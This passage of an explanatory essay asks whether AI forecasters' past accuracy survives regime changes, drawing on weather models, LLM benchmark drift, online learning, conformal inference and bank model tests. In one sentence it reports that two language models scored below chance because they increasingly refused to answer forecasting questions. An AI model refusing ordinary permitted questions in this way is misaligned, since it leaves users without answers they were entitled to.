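Four repeats out of ten is stronger evidence of skill if more entrants had a realistic chance. If 500 did and the rankings were pure luck, we would expect only 0.2 repeats, and four would be extremely unlikely. But many people in such contests answer only a few questions. If only 50 entrants had a realistic chance, luck alone would produce two repeats on average, and four or more about 10% of the time. The result therefore suggests some lasting skill but doesn't establish it, and it cannot show whether humans or AIs are more consistent. The standings also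 changed before the summer Cup ended, and the next Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

The Metaculus bot tournament gives better evidence of skill. In the spring, the ten bots that did best on one set of questions also did better as a team on the other set than larger groups that included weaker bots, so their ranking was not just luck. But both sets came from the same few months, so this does not show that the best bots in one regime will be the best in the next.

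A bot may also keep its name while the system behind it changes, because Metaculus lets developers switch to newer language models or rewrite their prompts during a season. A repeat placing may therefore be better evidence of the developer's skill than of the performance of any fixed system that someone could certify.

### Familiar questions and "truly weird" events

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it would be foolish to doubt superforecasters on the kinds of questions they have often answered, such as who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year. He argues that there is much less evidence about long-term, society-wide and "truly weird" events. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander,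 who supports such a treaty, decided that these systems were probably not reliable on this question. He admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

Anyone can dismiss an unwelcome forecast in this way, so the distinction needs evidence from events with known outcomes, such as recent progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems (famous problems in mathematics) that year,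 which it then did.

A single event that happens after a 5% forecast proves little, since one in 20 such events should happen. Some experts regard the run of errors as a single mistake, because all of these forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly in this field. If so, superforecasters did worse here than people with weaker records because they used the method that earned them their reputation.

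AI forecasters can also struggle with ordinary subjects when the questions are conditional. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute expect AIs to improve gradually at these questions, and a new test is under way. Until its results arrive, success on unconditional questions is weak evidence that an AI can compare policies.

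A question's wording does not always show whether the past is a good guide to its answer. One of Alexander's familiar examples is whether two countries will go to war within a year. People asked that about Russia and Ukraine in early 2022, when past wars were a poor guide.

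## Which parts of a record survive change?

Despite the failures in finance, epidemics and war, a forecaster's accuracy before a change can still help predict its accuracy afterward. In many tasks, old results lose their predictive value gradually, and a forecaster often keeps its rank among competitors even when all of them become less accurate.

### How quickly test results go out of date

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how well a language model's past scores predict its later ones. They tested 13 open models, six of which they also ran in a slower "thinking" mode, on 12 datasets of dated items. The tasks included answering questions about financial reports, classifying patents and rating the severity of software flaws. They scored each model separately on the material from each year, then tried to predict each year's score from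 the scores for earlier years.

Results became worse predictors as they aged. Errors grew steadily as the results went from one year old to eight, and the largest errors grew most. Monthly scores showed the same gradual decline, with no age at which results suddenly became useless.

| Basis for predicting the next score | Average error, yearly scores | Average error, monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
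| Average of all past results | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Latest result only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2, an AI model for forecasting data series | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest year cut the error by about a third compared with pooling all years. For monthly scores, the reduction was only a fifth, probably because a month contains fewer items and so gives a noisier score. Methods that smoothed over several months did better.

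Old results lost their value faster in a separate test on coding problems from 2023 to 2025. Predictions of a model's score for the next month were off by 15.5 points on average when they pooled all earlier months, and by 8.5 points when they used only the latest month. Models may have seen some of the older problems during training, which would inflate their early scores. But using only the latest month was still more accurate by a similar margin when Thomas and colleagues predicted only scores for months after each model's training had ended.

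These results count against the strong claim, because even the worst method in the table missed the next year's score by only about three points. They also show that change doesn't always lower performance. On newer material, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models got worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but better at answering questions about the news.

However, most of these tasks involve reading and classifying documents, which is very different from forecasting wars. The material also changed mostly by slow drift, so the study provides little evidence about abrupt breaks. It is also a kind of backtest, because all the models are recent while some of the material dates from 1999. A low score on old documents therefore shows how a modern model handles old text.

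### What an ageing model no longer knows

A language model's built-in knowledge ends when its training does, so it becomes more out of date each month. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) studied this in *Are LLMs Prescient?* with a benchmark called Daily Oracle. Every day, a language model writes questions from that day's news articles, and other models answer them without seeing the articles. The researchers gave eight models 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

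Over those five years, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, about the same as tossing a coin. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Giving the models earlier news articles often helped, but it did not stop the decline. Even when the models were given the article containing the answer, most did somewhat worse on later articles, although their accuracy was often around 90%. Dai and colleagues therefore suspect that the models lack recent facts and also have an outdated general picture of the world and its language.

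Only part of the decline can be a loss of forecasting ability. Many of the events happened before a model's training ended, so those questions tested its memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's yes-or-no accuracy fell by an average of about 5% a year before the end of its training data and 12% a year after it, which is consistent with forecasting being harder than remembering. But GPT-4's accuracy on the same questions fell more slowly after its training ended. Two other models scored below 50% because they increasingly refused to answer, which counted as wrong. No people answered the same questions, so the questions may also have become harder for everyone.

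### Accuracy and rank

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 81% in 2020 to 64% in 2024, but it ranked first of the eight models every year. The others also stayed in nearly the same order. The rank correlation between the 2020 and 2024 results is 0.93 for yes-or-no questions and 0.86 for multiple choice, where 1 would mean an identical order. The 2020 results were therefore a good guide to which model to choose in 2024, but they overstated how accurate it would be.

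To see why rank can last longer than accuracy, suppose a forecaster's score in each regime is the sum of three parts:

score = general skill + ease of the regime + fit with the regime.

A regime is equally easy or hard for every forecaster, so its difficulty cancels out when we compare two of them. A change that makes every question harder can lower all scores by 30 points without affecting their order. The order can still change if the new conditions alter the fit, which is how well each forecaster's methods suit current conditions.

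Suppose forecaster A is five points more skilled than forecaster B. If each forecaster's fit varies between regimes with a standard deviation of one point, A will almost always stay ahead. If it varies with a standard deviation of five points, the difference between their fits has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points. If that difference follows a bell curve, B will be ahead in about 24% of regimes.

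Thomas and colleagues separated these effects by splitting each prediction error into a part common to all 19 models and a part specific to one model. For monthly scores, using only the latest result reduced the total error by 20% but the model-specific error by only 3%. Most of the reduction came from tracking how hard the material was, which doesn't help in choosing between models. For yearly scores, the model-specific error fell by 26%, and choosing a model by its latest results roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

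### Do better systems stay better?

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), an influential early study of rank, Miller, Taori and colleagues tested a wide range of image-recognition models on familiar kinds of images and then on images from a different source. The tasks included recognising animals in wildlife photographs and land use in satellite images. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but the more accurate ones tended to remain more accurate. This held for models with different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The link was weaker in some cases, including for some artificially distorted images and for classifying tissue samples.

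In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed that the relationship can even reverse when training data contain both mislabelled examples and irrelevant features. A model has to rely on the irrelevant features to fit the mislabelled examples. This may do little harm while those features stay the same, but it can cause many errors once they change. The winter searches in Google Flu Trends may have caused a related problem.

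Ranks can also change gradually as the material changes. One task in Thomas and colleagues' study was to use a scientific paper's title to assign it to one of 172 subjects. Averaging all past results picked Llama 3.1 70B as the best model in all 11 test years, but the thinking version of Qwen3 32B was best in ten of them. Older papers, on which Llama had done better, still dominated the average. This was the worst such failure in the study.

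Most of this evidence compares AI systems with one another. These systems learn from similar data by similar methods, so the same changes may make them all less accurate. Those changes may affect people differently, so a stable ranking among AI systems is only indirect evidence that an AI will keep outperforming people.

### When the best forecaster is not good enough

A lasting rank may also be of little use. Suppose an aid agency sends emergency supplies whenever a system warns of a food crisis. A correct warning saves $300,000 and a false alarm costs $100,000. If a share *p* of the warnings are correct, the agency's average gain per warning is

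$300,000 × *p* − $100,000 × (1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above 25%. Now suppose a change in the climate or the local economy makes every system's warnings a third as likely to be correct:

| System | Correct warnings before | Average gain before | Correct warnings after | Average gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $140,000 | 20% | −$20,000 |
| B | 45% | $80,000 | 15% | −$40,000 |
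| C | 30% | $20,000 | 10% | −$60,000 |

The ranking is unchanged, and A is still twice as accurate as C. But the agency would now lose money by acting on any of the warnings, and it could not tell this from the ranking.

Knowing how the available forecasts rank is enough when someone has to use one of them. A hospital must plan for some number of patients, so it should use the best forecast it can get, even if that forecast is poor. But the hospital needs to know how accurate the forecast is to decide whether to act on it or how large a safety margin to add. Certifying a system means justifying reliance on a stated level of performance, so even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't be enough.

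### Superforecasters from one year to the next

The best evidence that human forecasters keep their rank comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of its participants superforecasters. *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept the title the next year. Luck alone would have kept about 2% of them there. The correlation between individual forecasters' results in successive years was about 0.65.

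This is much stronger evidence of lasting skill than the four repeat placings in the Metaculus Cup, but selection may not explain all of it. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 27% of the top 2% would still be there a year later with a correlation of 0.65. The project also put superforecasters together in teams, where they could share information and criticise each other's reasoning, which probably helped them stay ahead.

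The questions changed every year, so the superforecasters' skill was not tied to a particular set of events. But the superforecasters also read the news and could revise their methods. Their record therefore shows that some people can keep up with a changing world for several years, but not that a fixed method continues to work. It also covers mostly questions about the following year or less. When superforecasters later forecast progress in AI, they did worse than experts with no such record.

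### Weather

Weather is probably the field where an AI forecaster's record carries over best. As the climate warms, heatwaves become more common, but the same physical laws still connect today's weather with tomorrow's, so the change is largely covariate shift. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has one of the strongest records of any AI forecaster. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. It starts from the current state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step, repeating this for up to 15 days. Random variation in the model produces 50 or more possible futures for each storm. The developers trained it on decades of global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones.

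The developers settled the model's design using storms from 2022, then tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025, retraining it for each test year on data up to the end of the year before. For 2023 and 2024, its forecasts of a storm's position five days ahead were wrong by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading European physics-based system and 335 km for an earlier DeepMind model. It was also better at predicting rapid intensification, the sudden strengthening of a storm, which is rare and hard to predict. Its hits made up 0.5 of all hits, misses and false alarms, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading existing models.

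The model has also made public forecasts in real time since June 2025. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Over the whole Atlantic season, the model forecast both the path and the strength of storms more accurately than every other computer model. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that it led again in 2026. Up to early September, it predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

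The two seasons were different. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, which brought a quiet season in the Atlantic and a busy one in the Pacific. The first Atlantic hurricane of the year, Isaias, did not form until October. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* explains that the center kept its forecasts close to those of DeepMind's model, largely because of the model's record. Most physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different path. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Isaias struck the south-eastern United States as a major storm.

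This is good evidence that the model can keep its lead in unusual conditions. But strong El Niños had occurred several times in earlier decades, so 2026 was not wholly unlike the historical data. DeepMind also updates the model, so the two seasons are not a test of a single fixed system, and the record partly reflects the developers' work, as it does with the Metaculus bots.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

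A fixed physical mechanism helps an AI only if the AI has learned it. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the strongest storms from a model's training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

Researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another left out every period in which a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above was present anywhere in the world. A third left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether any failure was due to having less data. The researchers then tested all the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category.

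The versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, although they somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from the version trained without them, storms stopped strengthening near the limit of its training data and never reached the lowest pressures observed (lower central pressure means a stronger storm). When the researchers started this version from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

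Yet all the versions were about equally accurate for ordinary global weather, for weaker storms and for the paths of the strong storms, so an evaluator who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer any one version. Nothing in the forecasts themselves showed that they were unreliable, either.

The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean from its training data. A version trained on strong Pacific storms but no strong Atlantic ones could forecast some of the strong Atlantic storms. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, probably because different physical processes drive them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* extends this research to the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

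### Record heat and the choice of score

FourCastNet is an older model, and newer ones have done much better on some extremes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes. They scored how well each system's forecasts for land areas in 2022 predicted whether the weather would break the local record for that month, based on data since 1979, and by how much. The scores penalised false alarms as well as missed records. For heat and cold, the AI systems beat the leading European physics-based system at almost every distance beyond the old record and for almost every forecast length. As the records became more extreme, the AI systems' lead grew for heat but shrank for wind. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found that AI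 systems were better at forecasting record heat in every region they considered.

These findings may not contradict those of Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks a record in one place may be common in another, so the AI systems may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. By contrast, Sun and colleagues' most severe test removed strong tropical storms from every region.

Some earlier reports of failure were partly due to how researchers scored forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast the average, 40°C. If evaluators look only at days that broke the record, this forecast will always be two degrees too low, even though the model had the probabilities exactly right. A system that gives a 50% chance of a new record does not have this problem.

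The choice of score can therefore change the ranking. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that a physics-based model usually wins if evaluators count only cases where an extreme event occurred, because it predicts record-breaking weather much more often, but that AI models generally win if the score penalises false alarms more heavily. With calibration errors separated out, all the models contained similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every model in the same way before comparing them, and finds that the ranking hardly changes between moderate and record-breaking extremes.

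Some unusual cases reverse the ranking. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that the AI model Pangu-Weather forecasts the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but does worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly. A system can also improve in one respect but not another. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts for 41 storms from 2025 and finds that a DeepMind model forecast the storm's location better than the European system for about 90% of them, but still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

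### What decides how much carries over

The contrast between weather and the other fields suggests four features that matter.

A system can apply what it learned from old cases to new ones when the underlying mechanism is stable. The same processes drive strong storms in the Atlantic and the Pacific, so examples from one ocean helped with storms in the other. In markets, by contrast, traders change their strategies when they learn about a profitable pattern.

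A record also carries over better to new conditions if it covers many different past conditions. Weather data since 1979 include several strong El Niños and the full range of the world's climates. By contrast, the COVID-19 case forecasts in the US evaluation covered only three large waves, and most conflict deaths in recent data come from a few wars.

Forecasts that can be checked quickly produce more results before conditions change again. Evaluators can check a ten-day weather forecast after ten days, so they can compare two models over a whole season while both are still in use. A system that makes a five-year forecast about war may be out of use before anyone can check the result.

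Finally, people's reactions to forecasts can make past accuracy misleading, as happened with the warnings about Ebola, but they cannot change the weather.

| | Weather | Markets | Epidemics | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable mechanism | Yes | No | Partly, until behaviour or the virus changes | No |
| Past regimes in the data | Many | Few crises | Many for seasonal influenza, few for a new virus | Few major wars |
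| Feedback | Days | Fast for prices, but years to confirm skill | Weeks | Months to years |
| Reaction to forecasts | None | Strong | Often strong | Possible |
| What is most likely to last | Rank, and much of the accuracy outside unseen extremes | A reduced share of past returns | Accuracy on lagging outcomes, such as deaths | Knowledge of where the risk is high |

Four fields are too few to show how much each feature matters, especially since weather has the advantage on nearly every feature. But markets show that fast feedback isn't enough to make a record last, because profits can disappear even when traders can see their mistakes in prices within seconds.

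The features can also differ between questions in the same field. Forecasters can use many earlier winters to predict next winter's influenza admissions, but they have no such history for a new virus. This is a particular problem for general AI forecasters, whose overall scores combine questions about temperatures, share prices and wars. Two systems could earn the same average by doing well on different questions. The record of a system that did well mainly on temperatures is more likely to last, but it would be little help to someone who wants to know whether a war is about to start.

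## Can adaptation and monitoring replace a certificate?

If evaluators cannot certify how accurate a forecaster will be after its domain changes, they have two more modest options. They could certify how quickly it recovers from a change, or they could trust its record only until a fixed date or until monitoring shows that its errors have risen. Both options depend on new outcomes arriving soon enough to act on.

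### Following the best expert

Suppose ten models forecast the same epidemic and nobody knows which will do best. Researchers in online learning, which studies systems that update after every outcome, can offer a guarantee here without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. They call each model an expert and limit the combined system's regret:

regret = system's total loss − total loss of the best expert in hindsight.

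With *n* experts, the regret need not exceed a constant times log *n*, however many forecasts there are. But in a changing domain, the best single expert over the whole period may be mediocre in every regime. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, therefore chose a harder comparison. As *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) explains it, one splits the data into segments, picks an expert for each segment, and adds up their losses. If the best such sequence switches experts *k* times in *ℓ* forecasts, the system's extra loss grows in proportion to

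*k* log *n* + *k* log(*ℓ*/*k*).

For ten experts and 1,000 forecasts, leaving out a constant that depends on how losses are measured, this gives:

| Switches | Extra loss in total | Extra loss per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 461 | 0.46 |

If the loss on each forecast lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee is strong for one switch and nearly worthless for 100.

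Fixed share, the algorithm behind this result, gives each expert a weight and shrinks it according to the expert's losses. It then takes a small share of the total weight and divides it equally among all the experts, so that no weight becomes too small to recover. Suppose there are ten experts, and expert A's loss is 0.5 lower than the others' on each of the first 100 forecasts, after which expert B's is lower by the same margin. If weights shrink by a factor of e^(−loss) and there is no sharing, B needs another 100 forecasts to catch up with A. With a 1% share, B has more than half the total weight after 12 forecasts.

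The guarantee is relative only to the available experts. If all ten models give a peaceful country no chance of war, a system that perfectly tracks the best of them will also miss the war, yet its regret will be zero. Adding more experts makes it more likely that one will suit the next regime, but it also raises the extra loss.

In practice the gains have been modest. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) tested three adaptive weighting rules on ten simple models and three US waves. The best versions had lower (better) average interval scores than the individual models and the simple ways of combining them. But they improved the ranges more clearly than the central forecasts, and their 95% ranges still contained fewer than 95% of outcomes on average. Plain averaging remained competitive in several settings.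 The test also used final case counts, whereas forecasters at the time had to use figures that were later revised. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's live test, weighting models by their recent accuracy had made case forecasts worse.

### Ranges that correct themselves

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a single forecaster's ranges instead of choosing between forecasters. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for cases where the process may change in any way at all. The method keeps a level *α*ₜ and makes the next range just wide enough to have contained all but that share of past errors. After each outcome it updates the level:

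*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ).

Here *α* is the target miss rate, *γ* is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a 10% target, a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.10, the next level is

- after a miss, 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055
- after a hit, 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.105

After a miss, the next range is wide enough to have contained 94.5% of past errors, and after a hit, it is wide enough to have contained 89.5%. A miss raises this percentage nine times as much as a hit lowers it, so the changes balance only when one forecast in ten misses.

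The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If the level falls below 0, the method issues an infinite range, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the method issues an empty range, which always misses, so the level falls. It therefore stays between −0.05 and 1.05. The level's total movement equals 0.05 times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so that difference can never exceed

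0.95 / 0.05 = 19 misses.

The miss rate could still be 19 percentage points from its target after 100 forecasts, but after 1,000 it must be within 1.9 points, whatever happens in the world.

According to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), this guarantee depends on the update rule and not on how the forecaster builds its ranges. The guarantee is therefore very general, but a forecaster needs no skill to meet it. Someone who gives an infinite range nine times and an empty range the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage. Adaptive conformal inference can also produce infinite ranges. Three misses in a row lower the level from 0.10 to −0.035, and a hospital using the method would then get a range that includes every possible number of patients.

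A smaller step makes the ranges steadier but slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. With that step, if a break made every new error larger than all the old ones, and the method kept comparing them with the same old errors, it would miss 23 times in a row before the range became infinite. The best step size depends on how fast the world is changing, which nobody knows in advance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) therefore run eight step sizes side by side and weight them by recent performance, using a form of fixed share. In simulations with abrupt jumps, this adapted faster than two rival methods, but it was slightly less accurate when nothing changed.

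### Right on average, wrong after a break

Suppose a forecaster issues 1,000 daily ranges and aims to miss 10% of the time. It misses on 60 of 950 ordinary days and on 40 of the 50 days after a break. Its overall miss rate is exactly 10% because the extra hits on ordinary days offset the failures after the break, but its ranges covered only 20% of outcomes when the user most needed them.

In the original tests of adaptive conformal inference, Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of share prices. Fixed ranges failed badly for some companies, including the mortgage firm Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage throughout. But these coverage figures could hide a short run of misses. Each point on the coverage charts averages 500 trading days, about two years, so ten misses on ten consecutive days would lower it by less than two percentage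 points.

*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) distinguishes two users. An auditor wants a finished quarter's miss rate to be near 10%. A dispatcher bidding for tomorrow's electricity needs tomorrow's range to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Adaptive conformal inference meets the auditor's need, but a miss rate on target does not guarantee that the next day's range has that 90% chance.

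Pursuing the long-run target too strictly can make individual ranges worse. A perfect forecaster with a true miss rate of 10% will rarely miss exactly 100 times in 1,000 forecasts. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5, so anything from about 81 to 119 misses is normal. A method that must stay closer to 100 has to widen or narrow some ranges just to correct for luck. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that requiring the long-run miss rate to approach its target at the speed of ordinary chance, 1/√*T* after *T* forecasts, makes individual ranges worse by at most a constant factor when conditions are stable. They also prove that any faster requirement unavoidably pushes individual ranges away from their proper coverage. A regulator who demanded a near-perfect average would therefore encourage less reliable forecasts.

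### A guarantee about recovery

Li also studies a method whose recovery someone could certify. When the date of a change is known, the method builds its ranges only from errors since the change. If these errors are independent and come from one distribution, a formula gives a limit on how far the next range's coverage can be from 90%, on average. The table shows this limit and how long a user would wait to reach it.

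| Outcomes since the change | Average distance from 90%, at most | Wait with daily outcomes | With weekly outcomes | With monthly outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| 50 | 11 points | 50 days | 1 year | 4 years |
| 200 | 5 points | 200 days | 4 years | 17 years |

This is a real alternative to certifying a fixed system because it holds however large the change was. It is also conservative. In a simulation with a very large shift, the average distance at the 50th forecast was 3.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the best of five methods that ignored the date and 8.1 for ordinary adaptive conformal inference. But Li proves that in the worst case no method can shrink the distance faster than 1/√*n*, so halving the worst-case distance takes about four times as many outcomes.

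The method needs to know when the change happened, and while market operators announce new rules in advance, new virus variants emerge without notice. Restarting when little has changed also discards useful data. Li tested the method on 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, where the typical shift was small. Ten days after a decision, the restarted ranges were 12.8 points from their target on average, worse than all five methods that ignored the dates.

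Li's clearest real break came on 1 October 2021, when Australia's electricity market began settling trades every five minutes. A 90% range fixed beforehand would have covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Restarting didn't solve the problem either. On the 50th day, no method's range would have covered more than about 45% of the remaining days. The likely reason is that the market kept changing. In June 2022 its operator suspended normal trading during an energy crisis. The guarantee assumes a single new regime, so it no longer holds if a second change comes before the system has recovered from the first.

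### Recovery in a replayed pandemic

A language model can also adapt by keeping notes on its mistakes. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a system to forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations. Each week it predicted one of five trends for every US state, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. The researchers trained the underlying model on data through May 2021 and then left it unchanged. Once the outcomes were known, the system wrote a one-sentence lesson about each forecast, and it regularly turned repeated lessons into rules. For the next forecast, it looked up eight similar cases, favouring those from the current regime.

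In June 2022, for example, the BA.5 variant was spreading, but Florida's hospitalizations had been fairly steady. The fixed model forecast no change. EpiEvolve correctly forecast a moderate increase. It had a rule to expect one when a variant was emerging, recent weeks had been stable and vaccination was below 75%, and that rule had been right about 71% of the time.

The test covered 81 weeks and five variant regimes.

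| | Fixed model | Model with regular retraining | EpiEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.629 |
| Accuracy under Omicron BA.1 | 0.713 | 0.700 | 0.751 |
| Accuracy under Omicron BA.5 | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.563 |
| Average recovery time | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |

Lu and colleagues measured recovery as the time each system took to reach its own usual accuracy in the new regime, which can be lower than its accuracy in the old one. EpiEvolve recovered quickly under BA.5, but to a level far below its accuracy under BA.1. A hospital would learn little from a certificate guaranteeing recovery in two weeks unless it also stated the accuracy the system would recover to, which depends largely on the new regime.

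This is also a backtest on past regimes. Qwen3, the model used, appeared in 2025, so its original training text may describe these waves. The fixed version had the same advantage, so comparing the two is fairer than relying on either score alone. The settings Lu and colleagues used were also the best of those they tried on the same 81 weeks, although even the worst scored 0.612.

The more basic limit is that the test contains only four regime changes. Even if EpiEvolve had recovered quickly from all four and the next were comparable, the earlier calculation for surviving breaks would still allow a failure rate of up to 53%. Certifying recovery instead of accuracy runs into the same shortage of regimes, because each break tests recovery only once.

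### When should an alarm sound?

Monitoring requires a rule for deciding when errors have risen enough to matter. A stricter rule causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. In the table, an alarm sounds whenever the week's average error exceeds its usual level by a set number of standard deviations. The table assumes that weekly errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that a change raises the average by two standard deviations.

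| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 6 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 2 standard deviations | 44 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 3 standard deviations | 14 years | 6.3 weeks |

EpiEvolve includes an alarm of this type, set at two standard deviations. Raising the threshold to three lengthened its average recovery time from two weeks to three weeks. The system also raises an alarm when public surveillance identifies a new dominant variant, which triggered four of its seven alarms. This information can arrive before any forecast has failed, so using it partly avoids the trade-off.

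An alarm can also do better by adding up evidence over many forecasts instead of judging each week separately. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how well this can work. When false alarms must be rare, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

ln(average number of forecasts between false alarms) / *D*,

where *D* measures how different the new errors are from the old ones. If the miss rate rises from *p* to *q*,

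*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose users accept one false alarm per 1,000 forecasts on average. If the miss rate jumps from 10% to 50%, *D* is 0.51 and the alarm takes about 14 forecasts. If it rises only to 20%, *D* is 0.044 and the alarm takes about 156 forecasts, or 13 years of monthly forecasts. The smaller change therefore causes more extra misses before the alarm, about 16 instead of 5.

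### The traffic-light test for banks

Banks have used a formal alarm of this kind since the 1990s. Their risk models estimate value at risk, the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a test for these models. A bank counts its exceptions, the days when its loss exceeded the estimate, over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model should have about 2.5. The count determines the multiplier regulators use to calculate how much capital the bank must hold.

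| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if the true exception rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4–3.85 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.02% | 22% |

Under the test, a model loses trust gradually. A bank in the yellow zone can keep using its model but needs a larger safety margin, and its supervisor can consider whether the exceptions came from a faulty model or bad luck. This is more practical than a certificate that is either valid or void, because the bank doesn't have to replace its model immediately.

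It is slow, however. If a change raises the exception rate from 1% to 5% a day, a bank that starts with no exceptions will take 100 trading days on average to reach its fifth. Exceptions also stay in the count for 250 days, so a short shock can keep capital requirements high for months after the market has calmed down.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, markets moved so sharply that many banks recorded several exceptions within weeks. Applying the test as written would have raised their capital requirements and given them a reason to cut back trading during the panic. On 30 March the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase by reducing another part of their capital requirements. In April the European Central Bank lowered a different component of the multiplier for the same purpose. The European Union then changed its rules to let supervisors ignore exceptions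 from 2020 and 2021 that were not caused by faults in a bank's model.

These decisions are defensible. A model that relies largely on recent data will underestimate losses when a calm market suddenly turns volatile, and a wave of forced selling could have done more harm than the models' errors. But the supervisors had to exempt banks from the penalty during the kind of regime change that the test is meant to detect. A warning is useful only if people can act on it, which is harder when every bank gets one at once, as happened here. The same could happen if many hospitals or governments relied on one AI forecaster and had no other system to fall back on.

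### Certificates that expire

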